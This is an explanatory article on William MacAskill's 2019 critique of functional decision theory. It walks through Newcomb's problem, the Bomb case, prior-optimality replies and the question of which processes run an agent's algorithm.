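# William MacAskill's 2019 critique of functional decision theory and the replies

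## What is functional decision theory, and why did MacAskill write against it?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent with given beliefs and goals ought to choose. Most decision theorists agree that a rational agent maximises expected utility. For each option, she multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results, then picks the option with the highest total. They disagree about which probabilities to use. Causal decision theory (CDT) uses the probability that an act would cause an outcome. Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the probability of the outcome given that the agent has done the act.

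In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, proposed a third theory, functional decision theory (FDT). It treats an agent's decision as the output of a mathematical function that may also be computed elsewhere. Under FDT, she should choose as if she were setting that output everywhere the function is computed. The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill published a critique of FDT in 2019, and the argument has continued since.

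### Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion

The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophy in 1969. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), an agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would leave box A behind. She has already made her prediction and left. The agent may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only box B ("one-boxing").

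A causal decision theorist takes both boxes. Her choice cannot change what is in box B, so the probability p that it is full is the same whichever option she picks. One-boxing is then worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more. An evidential decision theorist takes only box B. If she learned that she had one-boxed, she would be 99% confident that the box was full, which makes one-boxing worth $990,000. Two-boxing would give her a 1% chance of $1,001,000 and a 99% chance of $1,000, which is worth $11,000.

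The discussion so far seems to favor EDT, but the smoking lesion problem, due to Brian Skyrms, seems to favor CDT. In the problem's imaginary world, smoking does not cause cancer. An arterial lesion makes people love smoking and, separately, gives 99% of those who have it a fatal lung cancer; people without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000. Under CDT she smokes, since smoking has no effect on the lesion. Under EDT she refrains, because smoking would be evidence that she has it. If smokers always have the lesion and abstainers never do, EDT's expected values are the same as before, $990,000 for refraining and $11,000 for smoking, so she gives up a harmless pleasure to get evidence that she doesn't have the lesion.

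Ellery Eells defended EDT by arguing that an agent who feels the urge to smoke already has all the available evidence about her lesion, so smoking adds none. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this defence, but call the smoking problem "badly confused" and keep it only for its historical importance. They put more weight on a case called XOR blackmail. A truthful predictor writes to a homeowner if and only if exactly one of two things is true: her house has no termites and she will pay him $1,000 on getting the letter, or it has termites and she will not pay. Under EDT she pays, since paying would be excellent evidence that the house has no termites. Under CDT and FDT she refuses, since paying has no effect on the termites.

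Yudkowsky and Soares want a rule that one-boxes in the first problem and smokes in the second. Allan Gibbard and William Harper had argued in 1978 that no rational agent could consistently do both, because the two problems share a structure. In each, something outside the agent's control settles whether she gets the million, and she then decides whether to take a sure thousand. Yudkowsky replied with a thought experiment in which a CDT agent can bind herself before the predictor makes its prediction or the cancer develops. She would bind herself to one-box, since that would cause the predictor to fill the box, but she would have no reason to bind herself not to smoke. Yudkowsky concluded that the two problems must differ in a way that matters to choice.

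### Subjunctive dependence

Yudkowsky and Soares say the difference is that the predictor models the agent's reasoning and the lesion does not. They illustrate this with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. Someone who sees the first display 7336 can be fairly sure that the second will too. Neither calculator affects the other, and they may differ in design, but their outputs match unless one malfunctions, because both compute the same sum.

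Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, their behaviour "subjunctively depends" on that function. They count causal dependence as a special case. A scribe in Paris who writes down whatever her calculator displays depends on its output both causally and subjunctively, because she would have written something different if the output had been different. Correlation alone is not subjunctive dependence. If the Paris calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

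On this view, an accurate predictor's model of the agent is something like a second calculator computing the same function. When an FDT agent asks what would happen if she two-boxed, she imagines her decision function giving the output "two-box", and so the predictor's model giving it too. The opaque box would then be 99% likely to be empty, so she takes one box. When she asks what would happen if she smoked, she imagines no change in the lesion, because the lesion doesn't compute her decision function. Her chance of cancer is the same either way, so she smokes. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that this reasoning doesn't require a belief in backward causation.

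Functional decision theory makes it difficult to compare options, because a function has only one output for a given input. At most one of the agent's options is therefore logically possible, just as 6288 + 1048 can only equal 7336. To compare her options, she needs logical counterfactuals, which are claims about what would be true if a mathematical fact were different. Philosophers call conditionals with impossible antecedents counterpossibles, and Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to reason with them.

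### The three rules in symbols

All three theories tell the agent to maximise expected utility and differ only in how she should imagine each option. Yudkowsky and Soares write the rules as follows:

EDT(P, x) = argmax over a ∈ A of E(V | OBS = x, ACT = a)

CDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a ∈ A of E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)

FDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a ∈ A of E(V | do(FDT(P̲, G̲, x̲) = a))

The last of these is the paper's equation 4. P is the agent's probability distribution, x is what she has observed, A is the set of available acts, and a is one of those acts. V is the utility of the outcome and E its expected value under P. "Argmax" picks out the act that makes the expression after it highest. OBS and ACT are variables standing for her observation and her physical act. G is a graph of what depends on what. Its arrows stand only for causation in CDT, but also for logical and mathematical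 dependence in FDT.

The vertical bar means "given that", and EDT simply conditions on the act as it would on any other evidence. CDT uses the do operator, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. To apply do(ACT = a), the agent sets that variable to a, recalculates everything downstream of it in the graph and leaves the rest unchanged. In Newcomb's problem the prediction is not downstream of the act, so CDT holds it fixed. FDT makes the same kind of intervention on a different variable. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a companion paper (Levinstein and Soares 2020), summarizes the idea as "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." The underlined expression FDT(P̲, G̲, x̲) is a variable inside the agent's own model that represents the output of the FDT procedure when its inputs are P, G and x. Both the act and the prediction are downstream of this variable, so FDT recalculates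 both.

Equation 4 takes the graph as given. Pearl worked out how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment, but no one has done the same for subjunctive dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

### Parfit's hitchhiker and the transparent boxes

The equations also treat the observation x differently. A CDT or EDT agent conditions on x, discarding the possibilities it rules out. An FDT agent instead uses x to select which variable she intervenes on. She sets the output of her decision procedure for the input x, then considers all the effects of that output, including effects on whether she would have seen x at all. Most of what people find strange in FDT comes from this step.

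In Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, an agent is dying in the desert. A driver will take her to the city only if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver cannot enforce the promise but detects lies with 99% accuracy, and being left to die is as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. Once in the city, a CDT agent has nothing to gain by paying. An EDT agent is already certain she has been rescued, so to her, paying would only be evidence that she will have less money. Neither pays, so neither can honestly promise to, and the driver usually leaves them both behind. An FDT agent pays because, counting a free ride as zero, a procedure that outputs "pay" in the city has an expected cost of $10,990 (a 99% chance of losing $1,000 and a 1% chance of being left to die), against $990,000 for one that outputs "refuse".

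The transparent Newcomb problem, from Gary Drescher, has the same form. Both boxes are see-through, and the predictor has filled box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would leave box A behind on seeing both boxes full. Under CDT and EDT, an agent who sees two full boxes should take both, for $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. Under FDT, she should leave the $1,000 in box A. If the agent's procedure outputs "one-box" when she sees that box B is full, there is a 99% chance that she finds it full and gets $1,000,000, and a 1% chance that the predictor errs and the agent finds it empty, in which case she takes both boxes for $1,000. The expected value is $990,010. If the procedure outputs "two-box", the expected value is $11,000.

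Yudkowsky and Soares admit that one-boxing here "may seem rather strange", since the million is visible. They reply that anyone who would pay the driver is already doing the same thing, and that people who judge the two cases differently are probably responding to the framing. They add that CDT and EDT agents would commit to one-boxing if they had advance notice. An FDT agent acts as she would have committed to act.

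### Acts, policies and updateless decision theory

If what an agent would do on seeing a full box helps determine whether she sees one, perhaps she should choose a policy, a rule that assigns an act to every observation she might make, rather than a single act. Under Equation 4, she chooses a single act. The equation sets the procedure's output for the observation she has actually made and relies on her beliefs about its outputs for other observations. In two footnotes, Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a version in which the agent chooses a policy and then looks up her act in it. They left it out for ease of exposition, believing that it matters only in problems with several agents.

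An example from the LessWrong discussion *Let's Discuss Functional Decision Theory* shows how it can matter whether an agent chooses an act or a policy. Two people wake up, one in a red room and one in a blue room, and each must press button A or button B. If they press different buttons, each gets $100. Someone choosing only her act in the red room has to guess what the same reasoning would yield in the blue room, and she has no basis for preferring either button. Someone choosing a policy can decide to press A in the red room and B in the blue room. In a one-person version from the same discussion, a predictor works out what she would have pressed had her room been the other colour, and pays her if the buttons differ. A participant reported Soares as saying that he knew of no case that required choosing a policy without some multi-agent coordination. Whether the one-person version is a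 counterexample depends on whether the predictor counts as a second agent.

Choosing a policy is central to updateless decision theory (UDT), which grew out of Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Dai's agent never explicitly updates on what it observes. His first example is counterfactual mugging, in which an agent with $100 faces a fair coin toss. On heads, it must decide whether to hand over the $100. On tails, it receives $10,000 if a predictor judges that it would have paid on heads. An agent that updates on heads considers only the $100 loss. Dai's agent pays because, before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected final balance of $5,050 if the predictor is reliable, compared with $100 for refusing.

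Dai's first version still chose an output only for the input received. A later version, UDT 1.1, chooses a whole policy, which gives an output for every possible input. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the expected utility of a policy f as EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) U(E), where E is a possible history of the world, M(f, E) is the probability the agent assigns to E if it adopts f, and U(E) is the utility of E. The agent finds the policy f* with the highest expected utility and, on receiving observation X, does f*(X).

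MIRI's *New paper* announcement (2017) describes FDT as a generalisation of UDT, and as an umbrella term that carries fewer philosophical commitments and is easier to explain. It also calls FDT the successor to Yudkowsky's earlier timeless decision theory, which went wrong by conditioning on observations. FDT and UDT do not match perfectly, however. Soares recalled in the LessWrong discussion that Dai did not endorse FDT's reliance on causal-style graphs and declined to be a co-author partly for that reason. So "FDT" can mean equation 4 as printed, the policy version its authors prefer, or the whole family, and a criticism of one may not apply to the others.

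### The 2019 post

MacAskill (2019) published *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* on 13 September on LessWrong, the main online forum of the rationalist community, a loose movement devoted to reasoning well that formed largely around Yudkowsky's writing. The researcher Carl Shulman had suggested the idea as a way to get at the disagreement without a large commitment of time. MacAskill observed that many rationalists took FDT and its variants very seriously while academic decision theorists did not, and that the academics had said little about it in public. One exception was Wolfgang Schwarz, who had published his critical referee report on the 2017 paper in 2018. The divide was not total, since *The Journal of Philosophy* accepted Levinstein and Soares's paper in the autumn of 2019.

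In the post, MacAskill described himself as not much of a decision theorist, apologised that it was sloppier than a philosophy paper and had few references, and warned that he was unlikely to have time for the comments. He also asked readers to take the criticism as a sign of respect. He mainly criticised the 2017 paper, but had also read a revised draft of *Cheating Death in Damascus*. Abram Demski, a MIRI researcher, commented on a draft of the post.

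He set up the dispute as one about correlations. In CDT, correlations between an act and the rest of the world count only where the act causes them; in EDT they all count. FDT adds to the causal ones just those that run through the output of the agent's algorithm. He wrote P(S † A) for the probability of a state S were that algorithm to output A, and added that he was not claiming it was clear what this meant. His charges were:

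- FDT sometimes gives bizarre advice, recommending an option that is certain to be worse for the agent than another she could take.
- It fails to one-box in most instances of Newcomb's problem, although one-boxing was a large part of its motivation.
- It makes what is rational jump with arbitrarily small changes in the world.
- Its advice is deeply indeterminate, because there is no fact of the matter about which algorithm a physical process is running.
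- The claim that it gets the most utility is vague, and implausible on any precise reading.

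## Does the Bomb case show that FDT gives irrational advice?

MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* supports its charge of bizarre advice with a case called Bomb. An agent faces two open boxes, Left and Right, and must take one. Left holds a live bomb, and if she takes it she will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but she has to pay $100 to take it. A long-dead predictor simulated her to see which box she would choose. It put a bomb in Left if it predicted she would take Right, and nothing there if it predicted she would take Left. The predictor is wrong only once in a trillion trillion (10^24) predictions. It left her a note saying that it had predicted Right and so had put the bomb in Left.

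The agent is the last person in the universe. She has a happy life, but she will never meet another agent or face another choice that someone has predicted. So she has no reputation to protect, and taking Left cannot get her better treatment later.

Under CDT and EDT she takes Right, because both theories treat the bomb as given and losing $100 is better than dying. MacAskill argues that under FDT she takes Left, even though she can see the bomb there. She considers what would follow from each possible output of her decision procedure. If it gave "Right", the simulation would have given "Right" too, so the bomb would be there and she would pay $100. If it gave "Left", the simulation would have given "Left" too, so there would be no bomb and she would keep her $100. The second result is better, so she takes Left.

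### The numbers

Whether FDT favors Left depends on how bad burning to death is for the agent, and MacAskill doesn't give that a monetary value. Let D be the amount of money whose loss would be as bad for her as burning to death. Suppose that the predictor worked out what she would do on seeing a bomb in Left, and that she would take Left at no charge if she found it empty.

If her policy is to take Left even when she sees a bomb, she finds the box empty unless the predictor errs, so her expected cost is D/10^24. If her policy is to take Right on seeing a bomb, she almost always sees one and pays, so her expected cost is about $100. Left is therefore the better policy only if D is below about $10^26, which is roughly a trillion times the world's annual economic output. If D is $1 million, a figure that defenders of FDT have used, the expected cost of the Left policy is a billionth of a billionth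 of a dollar. An agent who would pay any sum, however large, to avoid burning takes Right even under FDT, but by the same standard she could hardly justify taking even a tiny risk of death to save $100, such as the risk of crossing a road.

Once she has seen the bomb, Left costs her D and Right costs her $100. If D is $1 million, Left leaves her $999,900 worse off than Right. Both calculations are correct, and the dispute is over which should guide her choice.

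### Guaranteed Payoffs

MacAskill thinks the agent in Bomb should obviously choose by comparing what would happen to her if she took each box, given where the bomb is. He defends a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that an agent who is certain of the state of the world, and of what each act would bring her, should take the act with the highest payoff. She doesn't need expected utility, because it is a tool for handling uncertainty and she has none. He thinks any plausible decision theory must respect this principle. If we stipulate that the agent in Bomb is certain what each box would do to her, then FDT violates it.

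One might object that nobody should ever be certain of a fact about the physical world. MacAskill replies that an agent gives probability 1 to any proposition in her evidence, so whether she can be certain depends on what we count as evidence. He adds that a similar principle could require only near-certainty. The arithmetic supports him. If D is $1 million, Right has the lower expected cost for anyone who gives the bomb's presence more than a 0.01% chance and treats its presence as independent of her choice, so a little doubt about her eyesight would not make Left the better option.

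### Judging the choice by the odds beforehand

Abram Demski replied that FDT should be judged by a different standard, prior-optimality, which evaluates a choice by its expected utility under the probabilities that define the decision problem, before the agent has observed anything. By that standard, Left is the better choice as long as D is below the threshold. Demski compared MacAskill's objection to the complaint of a gambler who has lost a bet at trillion-trillion-to-one odds and now says that the bet was irrational. Vaniver, a MIRI employee who had edited *Cheating Death in Damascus*, similarly compared it to mocking the passengers of a crashed plane for having boarded. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory*, a LessWrong post from November 2021, argues for Left from the same frequencies, since an agent who takes Left keeps both her life and her money in all but one of 10^24 cases.

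Demski argued that the earlier odds still count after the agent knows how things turned out. He said that nobody should state a decision problem without a well-specified way of putting agents into it, which he called its "construction", and that we should assess agents by how they do across the whole construction. Bomb's description includes a predictor with an error rate, which implies that things could have gone otherwise. Followers of CDT or EDT see Bomb as the same problem as a bare choice between certain death and a $100 fee, while followers of FDT see the two as radically different.

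Demski also pointed out that this defence needs no logical counterfactuals. We can model Bomb as a one-player game, where a strategy specifies what the player does at every point she might reach. Taking Left is part of the strategy with the highest expected payoff at the start of the game. That strategy fails only a stricter test, subgame-optimality, which requires it to be best from each later point as well.

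MacAskill had objected to an earlier form of the proposal with an example about sandwiches. Suppose he at first thought he preferred avocado to hummus, but then tasted both and found that he preferred hummus. He said that avocado has the higher expected utility by his prior, yet he should obviously choose hummus. Demski replied that the standard applies to policies. Suppose the prior gives a 60% chance that he will prefer avocado, and that the sandwich he prefers is worth 1 and the other 0. By that prior, a policy of always choosing avocado has an expected value of 0.6, while a policy of choosing whichever he turns out to prefer has an expected value of 1. So even judged by the prior, he should choose hummus once he learns that he prefers it. The two standards lead to different choices only when what an agent would do in one situation affects what happens in another, as it does in Bomb.

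That deals with the sandwich example, but the gambler and the passengers are poor comparisons. The gambler has already lost his money, and the passengers can't get off the plane. The agent in Bomb has lost nothing yet and can still avoid the bomb by paying $100. Few people would object if she had to choose before the boxes were opened and took Left, since it would be an excellent gamble then, but MacAskill objects to taking Left after they are open.

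Still, those who appeal to prior-optimality answer MacAskill's charge directly. They accept the case as he described it, including that the agent burns, and reject his principle. Demski said he most wanted to convey that there is a coherent sense in which Left is optimal, whether or not one agrees with it, and he succeeded. But he did not show that someone looking at a bomb has reason to care about that sense. Vaniver conceded that the step from considering only what lies downstream of an act to considering everything "does need justification", and that the case for it had not been as compelling as it should be.

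### What did the simulation see?

Other replies question whether MacAskill fully specified the problem. Wei Dai noted in the comments on MacAskill's post that MacAskill doesn't say what the simulated agent saw. If she saw an empty Left box, she took it because it was free. A bomb in the real box then means the predictor has made its one-in-10^24 mistake. The real agent should take Right, and under UDT she does.

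The expected costs confirm this. In each row of the table, the agent takes Left whenever she finds it empty.

| Basis of the calculation | Left on seeing a bomb | Right on seeing a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Before the prediction; the simulation sees a bomb | D/10^24 | About $100 |
| Before the prediction; the simulation sees an empty Left box | D/10^24 | $100/10^24 |
| After the agent has seen the bomb | D | $100 |

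In the second row, Right is better whenever burning is worse than losing $100. Taking Right on seeing a bomb no longer makes a bomb more likely, so FDT and Guaranteed Payoffs both recommend Right. MacAskill evidently had the first row in mind, because his explanation of why an FDT agent takes Left assumes the simulation faces the same choice she does.

In 2026 a defender of FDT raised a further problem with the note, arguing that an ordinary predictor, one that forecasts what an agent will do and quietly acts on the forecast, could not leave her an informative note. The predictor must write the note before simulating her reading it, but the result of the simulation determines whether there will be a bomb, so the note can't reveal whether there is one. To leave an informative note, the predictor would have to work out what she would do if she saw the note and a bomb, then leave both if the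 answer was Right and neither if it was Left.

A commenter on *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, a LessWrong post from August 2025, reached a related result by counting policies. The agent might find no note, a note predicting Left or a note predicting Right, and she chooses between two boxes in each case, so she has eight possible policies. One is to do the opposite of whatever the note predicts. Every truthful note would then make the predictor wrong, so a predictor that chose whether to leave a note without regard to her policy could leave truthful ones at most once in 10^24 times. The commenter concluded that an FDT agent takes Right on most ways of filling in the missing details.

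These criticisms of the wording are fair, but they don't answer the objection to FDT, because the case is easy to repair. Bomb*, a version published in 2026, drops the note and the simulation. Both boxes are transparent. The predictor put a bomb in Left if and only if it expected the agent to take Right on seeing one there. The error rate of one in 10^24 applies to exactly that situation. Taking Right sets off a glitter bomb that takes hours to clean up, instead of costing $100, which would be worth little to the last person in the universe. The first row of the table now applies unambiguously, with the cleanup in place of the $100, and an agent who follows FDT takes Left and burns.

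### The agent as the simulation

*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* accepts that an FDT agent takes Left but denies that she does so knowing she will burn. For the prediction to work, the simulated agent has to see what the real one sees. So an agent who sees a bomb can't tell whether she is real or simulated. If she is the simulation, choosing Left burns nobody and leads the predictor to leave the real Left box empty.

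The post explains the idea with a coin toss. An agent wakes in one of two identical white rooms, depending on how a fair coin fell, and is offered a box. The box contains $10,000 if the coin fell heads and a $100 fine if it fell tails, so taking it has an expected value of $4,950. The agent doesn't know how the coin fell, so it is no use asking her whether she should take the box given that the coin fell tails. According to the post, MacAskill makes the same mistake when he asks what the agent in the Bomb case should do given that the bomb is real.

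Stuart Armstrong had put the point more strongly in 2019. If the agent's policy is to take Left, the simulation always sees a bomb, whereas the real agent sees one only once in 10^24 cases. Anyone who sees a bomb and would take Left is therefore almost certainly the simulation. But he thought the agent should take Right if the predictor used some method other than simulation and she knows that it predicted Right.

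Even if there is a simulation, the reply works only for an agent who cares what happens to the real person outside it. Dai acknowledged this in the same comment thread, calling it a version of the Bomb argument that "actually works". An agent who cares only about herself, meaning whoever is making the choice, should take Right. Left will kill her if she is real, and if she is the simulation, her choice makes no difference to her because she will stop existing as soon as she makes it. UDT cannot represent her preferences because it assigns utilities to whole histories of the world, without marking which person in the history is "me", so in effect it makes an agent altruistic towards her copies.

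Dai thought this was a problem for applying UDT to humans, who plausibly do have such selfish values, but not for designing AI, since it seemed to make no sense to give an AI those values. Another commenter objected that even a selfish person would want to bind herself to choosing Left before opening her eyes. Dai agreed, but was unsure what to say to her if she replied that she had not in fact bound herself.

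The reply also depends on the predictor using a simulation, a detail that MacAskill could have left out. A commenter on the 2025 post suggested a predictor that carefully analyses the agent's brain instead. The FDT calculation is unchanged, but the agent no longer has any particular reason to think she might be a simulation. A defender could argue that any sufficiently accurate model of a conscious person must itself be conscious, but the theory of choice would then depend on a large claim about minds. The reply avoids violating Guaranteed Payoffs only by making the agent uncertain of something MacAskill stipulated that she knows. It therefore changes the case, and it does not apply to a version that rules out the uncertainty.

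A commenter on *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* offered a variant that doesn't require the agent to wonder whether she is simulated. A program has a definite output even for inputs it will never receive, and a predictor can use that output. Similarly, an agent has a definite response to seeing the bomb, even if that response means she will almost never see it. On this view, the scene MacAskill describes is "almost completely not real" for an agent who takes Left. But the predictor does err once in 10^24 times, and then a real person faces a real bomb. Dismissing her situation as too rare to count applies prior-optimality again.

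### Other cases that break the principle

Several commenters, including Armstrong, challenged the Guaranteed Payoffs principle itself, using Parfit's hitchhiker. In that case, the agent has reached the city and is certain that paying the driver will leave her $1,000 poorer. If she follows the principle, she refuses, so anyone who thinks she should pay must reject it, whatever they think of Bomb.

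Vaniver added a case in which a good predictor offers the agent a bet on a fair coin toss, with its $2 against her $1. If she calls the toss correctly, she may demand the $2, but the predictor pays only if it expects that she would have paid after losing. If she calls it wrongly, she may pay the $1 or back out. Her choice affects nothing else in her life. She calls heads, and the coin lands tails.

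She is now certain that paying will cost her $1 and backing out will cost nothing, so under Guaranteed Payoffs she backs out. But an agent with that policy also collects nothing when she wins, so the bet is worth $0 to her. An agent who pays her losses wins $2 half the time and loses $1 half the time, for an average gain of 50 cents. Vaniver complained that the principle "prevents you from cooperating with yourself" across the different ways events might have gone.

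The hitchhiker who pays is alive because she is someone who pays, so she is paying for something she received. The agent who takes Left in Bomb gets nothing in return, because all the benefits of her policy lie in outcomes that did not occur. Vaniver's bet is closer to Bomb, because the loser pays for a prize she would have won only if the coin had landed the other way. Someone who would pay the dollar has accepted the form of reasoning that leads to Left, though in Bomb the loss is much larger but also much less likely.

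This reply shows that MacAskill can't treat Guaranteed Payoffs as common ground, but it doesn't establish that Left is right. A supporter of CDT can refuse to pay in both cases and add, as MacAskill does, that it may still be good to be the sort of person who pays. Someone who pays in both cases might conclude that the principle has exceptions without agreeing that Bomb is one of them.

The defender of FDT who raised the problem of the note also proposed reading Bomb as a ransomware attack. An extortionist can encrypt a company's data and demand $100. The attack leaves the extortionist worse off if the company refuses to pay, so the extortionist attacks only companies that seem likely to give in, and almost never attacks one with a firm policy of refusing. If the extortionist misjudges such a company and attacks it anyway, the company loses its data by following a policy that normally protects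 it.

The analogy makes choosing Left look less strange, since people admire those who refuse to pay blackmail. But it gives the predictor a motive that MacAskill's predictor lacks. A company that refuses to pay also discourages future attackers, whereas the agent in Bomb will never face another predictor. Without that advantage, the case raises the old game theory question of whether it can be rational to carry out a commitment that no longer benefits the agent.

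### The size of the stakes

Another commenter on MacAskill's post blamed the reaction to Bomb on its extreme payoffs. The commenter thought most people would refuse to press a button that gave them $100 but had a one in 10^24 chance of burning them to death, though they accept far greater risks every day for less. If people misjudge the button, they may misjudge Bomb for the same reason.

It is also reasonable to doubt the stated error rate, since nobody could have good evidence that a predictor fails only once in 10^24 times. If D is $10 million, Right is the better policy even by the prior if there is more than a one in 100,000 chance that the bomb will be there whatever the agent's policy. Readers who can't believe the stated error rate may be responding to a different problem, in which an FDT agent would also take Right.

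The commenter suggested removing both distortions by replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and making the predictor less accurate. Suppose it errs 1% of the time. A policy of taking Left on seeing the fine then costs $10 on average, and a policy of taking Right costs $99, so an FDT agent still takes Left. Some people who recoil from FDT's advice in Bomb may accept this less shocking result. But an agent who sees the fine in the box and takes Left still pays $1,000 when she could have paid $100, which violates Guaranteed Payoffs just as choosing to burn does.

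## Is there a fact about which processes run your algorithm?

In the Bomb case, most people on both sides assume that the predictor's simulation runs the agent's algorithm. MacAskill questions that kind of assumption in the later sections of *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*.

### Predicting from nationality

Suppose that Scots tend to one-box in Newcomb's problem and the English tend to two-box. A predictor could then beat chance by finding out where agents come from, without modelling anyone's reasoning. She could also go by how an agent has acted in the past. She doesn't need to be very accurate, because with the usual payoffs, an EDT agent takes only box B if it thinks she is right more than 50.05% of the time.

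If the prediction is based on nationality, an FDT agent treats the contents of box B as fixed and takes both boxes, because her nationality is not an output of her algorithm. MacAskill thinks the vast majority of ways to predict a choice are like this.

Stuart Armstrong replied in the comments that two-boxing is obviously right when nationality fixes the prediction. If the predictor fills box B for every Scot and for nobody else, a Scot gets $1,001,000 by taking both boxes and $1,000,000 by taking one. An English agent gets $1,000 by taking both and nothing by taking only box B. Vaniver similarly said that the agent should ask whether her decision can control the features the predictor uses.

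Another commenter pointed out that EDT might give the same advice, because if the agent knows she is English, one-boxing is no evidence that box B is full. The theories disagree only if she doesn't know which group she belongs to. Suppose she doesn't know, there are as many Scots as English, 90% of Scots one-box, and 90% of the English two-box. Under EDT, one-boxing then has an expected value of $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000, so she one-boxes. Under CDT and FDT, she takes both boxes.

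This version has the same structure as the smoking lesion, where Yudkowsky and Soares want the agent to ignore the correlation, so they should want it to two-box here. MacAskill considered this answer, which Demski had suggested to him, and said that it removes much of the motivation for FDT, because the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked. That is a fair complaint from someone who one-boxes because it is good evidence of a full box. But Yudkowsky and Soares were writing for people who want to one-box and also to smoke, and those people need a rule that ignores some correlations.

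Demski was more sympathetic to the charge than Armstrong. He agreed that FDT seems to two-box more often than its supporters would like, and said that some formal versions fail when the agent can work out the predictor's output. He also thought nationality might not be completely independent of the agent's reasoning. For example, perhaps 10% of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, which explains why they and the agent two-box. If she had one-boxed, they might have too, though probably not enough of them to change the prediction.

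If a predictor relies on the agent's past choices, it isn't clear whether the prediction depends on her present decision function, because those choices came from something like the reasoning she is using now. FDT can't determine what she should do until someone settles this question, and Yudkowsky and Soares offer no method for settling it. For this reason, MacAskill calls their theory "a promissory note".

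### Sudden switches in advice

MacAskill's next objection starts with a physical condition, like the lesion, that makes people one-box and also causes money to appear in box B. An FDT agent ignores this correlation and takes both boxes. In a second version, the money gets there because someone inspects the agent for the condition and fills the box if she has it. MacAskill presumes that FDT's supporters would now recommend one-boxing because someone is making a prediction, and he asks why that should matter so much when the person might barely understand what they are doing. He also imagines a series of cases in which the condition gradually becomes more complicated and more like a predictor. At some point in the series, a tiny physical change must switch FDT's advice from two-boxing to one-boxing.

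Vaniver rejected the first example, arguing that adding a person who inspects the condition doesn't make the condition depend on the agent's decision, so an FDT agent two-boxes either way. Vaniver, Armstrong and Demski all replied to the series that any rule for picking the best option will switch abruptly somewhere. For example, if one hotel's price gradually rises past another's, a traveller will at some point change her booking.

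In Newcomb's problem, let q be the agent's probability that the prediction depends on her decision function, and suppose the predictor is perfect if it does. Compared with two-boxing, one-boxing gains her $999,000 if the prediction depends on her function and loses her $1,000 if it doesn't. Her expected gain from one-boxing is q × $1,000,000 − $1,000, so she should one-box if q is above 0.1% and two-box if it is below. At 0.1% the two options have the same expected value, so a small mistake about q near that point costs her very little.

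But MacAskill is worried about a slightly different jump, in how much the agent gains by one-boxing. If a process either runs her algorithm or doesn't, one tiny physical change takes that gain from −$1,000 to $999,000, whereas cutting a hotel's price by a penny changes the gain from choosing it by only a penny. The hotel reply works only if dependence comes in degrees, or if the agent's confidence in it changes gradually along the series.

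Demski's better reply was that tiny physical changes can also alter what causes what. A loose wire can determine whether pressing a switch does anything, and nobody thinks this discredits CDT. To keep his objection, MacAskill has to show that running the same algorithm is a less real relation than causation.

### The two calculators

He tries to show this with two calculators. One is ordinary. The other comes from a foreign land and is identical, except that it shows a minus sign whenever the first wouldn't and leaves it out whenever the first would show it. For 2 + 3, the first displays 5 and the second −5.

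If the minus sign means what it usually does, the foreign calculator adds the numbers and then reverses the sign of the answer, so the two machines run different algorithms. But if people there write positive numbers with a minus sign and negative numbers without one, "−5" means five and both machines just add. MacAskill thinks there is no further fact about which algorithm the second machine is "really" running. Whether a predictor's simulation runs the agent's algorithm would likewise depend on how we interpret it, and she should one-box if it does and two-box if it doesn't.

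Armstrong replied that the calculators are clearly isomorphic, meaning that they match once we relabel their inputs and outputs. Functions f and g are isomorphic if there are reversible relabellings r and s such that g(r(x)) = s(f(x)) for every input x. For the calculators, r leaves the inputs alone and s changes the sign. The ordinary calculator gives f(2, 3) = 5, and the foreign one displays s(5) = −5. Armstrong also imagined a simulation that answers in French. The agent can compare "one-box" paired with "une boîte" against "two-box" paired with "deux boîtes", and see that the first pair is better for her.

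This deals with the calculator example. The agent doesn't need to know what the simulation's output means, only which output leads the predictor to fill the box. But allowing relabelling makes another of MacAskill's worries more pressing. On most accounts of physical computation, a process runs an algorithm if some mapping pairs its physical states with the algorithm's states. There can be many such mappings, so one process may run many algorithms at once. Part of the US economy might happen to match FDT's algorithm. To imagine her algorithm giving a different output, the agent would then have to imagine a different economy too. If the mapping paired "two-box" with an economic boom, she might take both boxes for that reason.

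Armstrong would use only the interpretations that are relevant to the problem. That is sensible, but we must already know that the simulation is relevant and the economy isn't. Demski agreed that a successful account must rule out these accidental matches, and called them one of the main obstacles to finding such an account. He still thought there had to be a fact about which computations a system runs, because he believed that whether an organism is suffering depends on its computations. That gives MacAskill a reason to accept such facts only if he shares Demski's view of the mind.

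### Imagining a different output

Even if the predictor runs an exact copy of the agent's algorithm, FDT needs logical counterfactuals. MacAskill says that when he tries to imagine 6288 + 1048 not equalling 7336, he imagines either a completely different mathematics or one in which every statement is true. Physics depends on mathematics, so he then imagines a valueless world without atoms, which doesn't help him choose between boxes.

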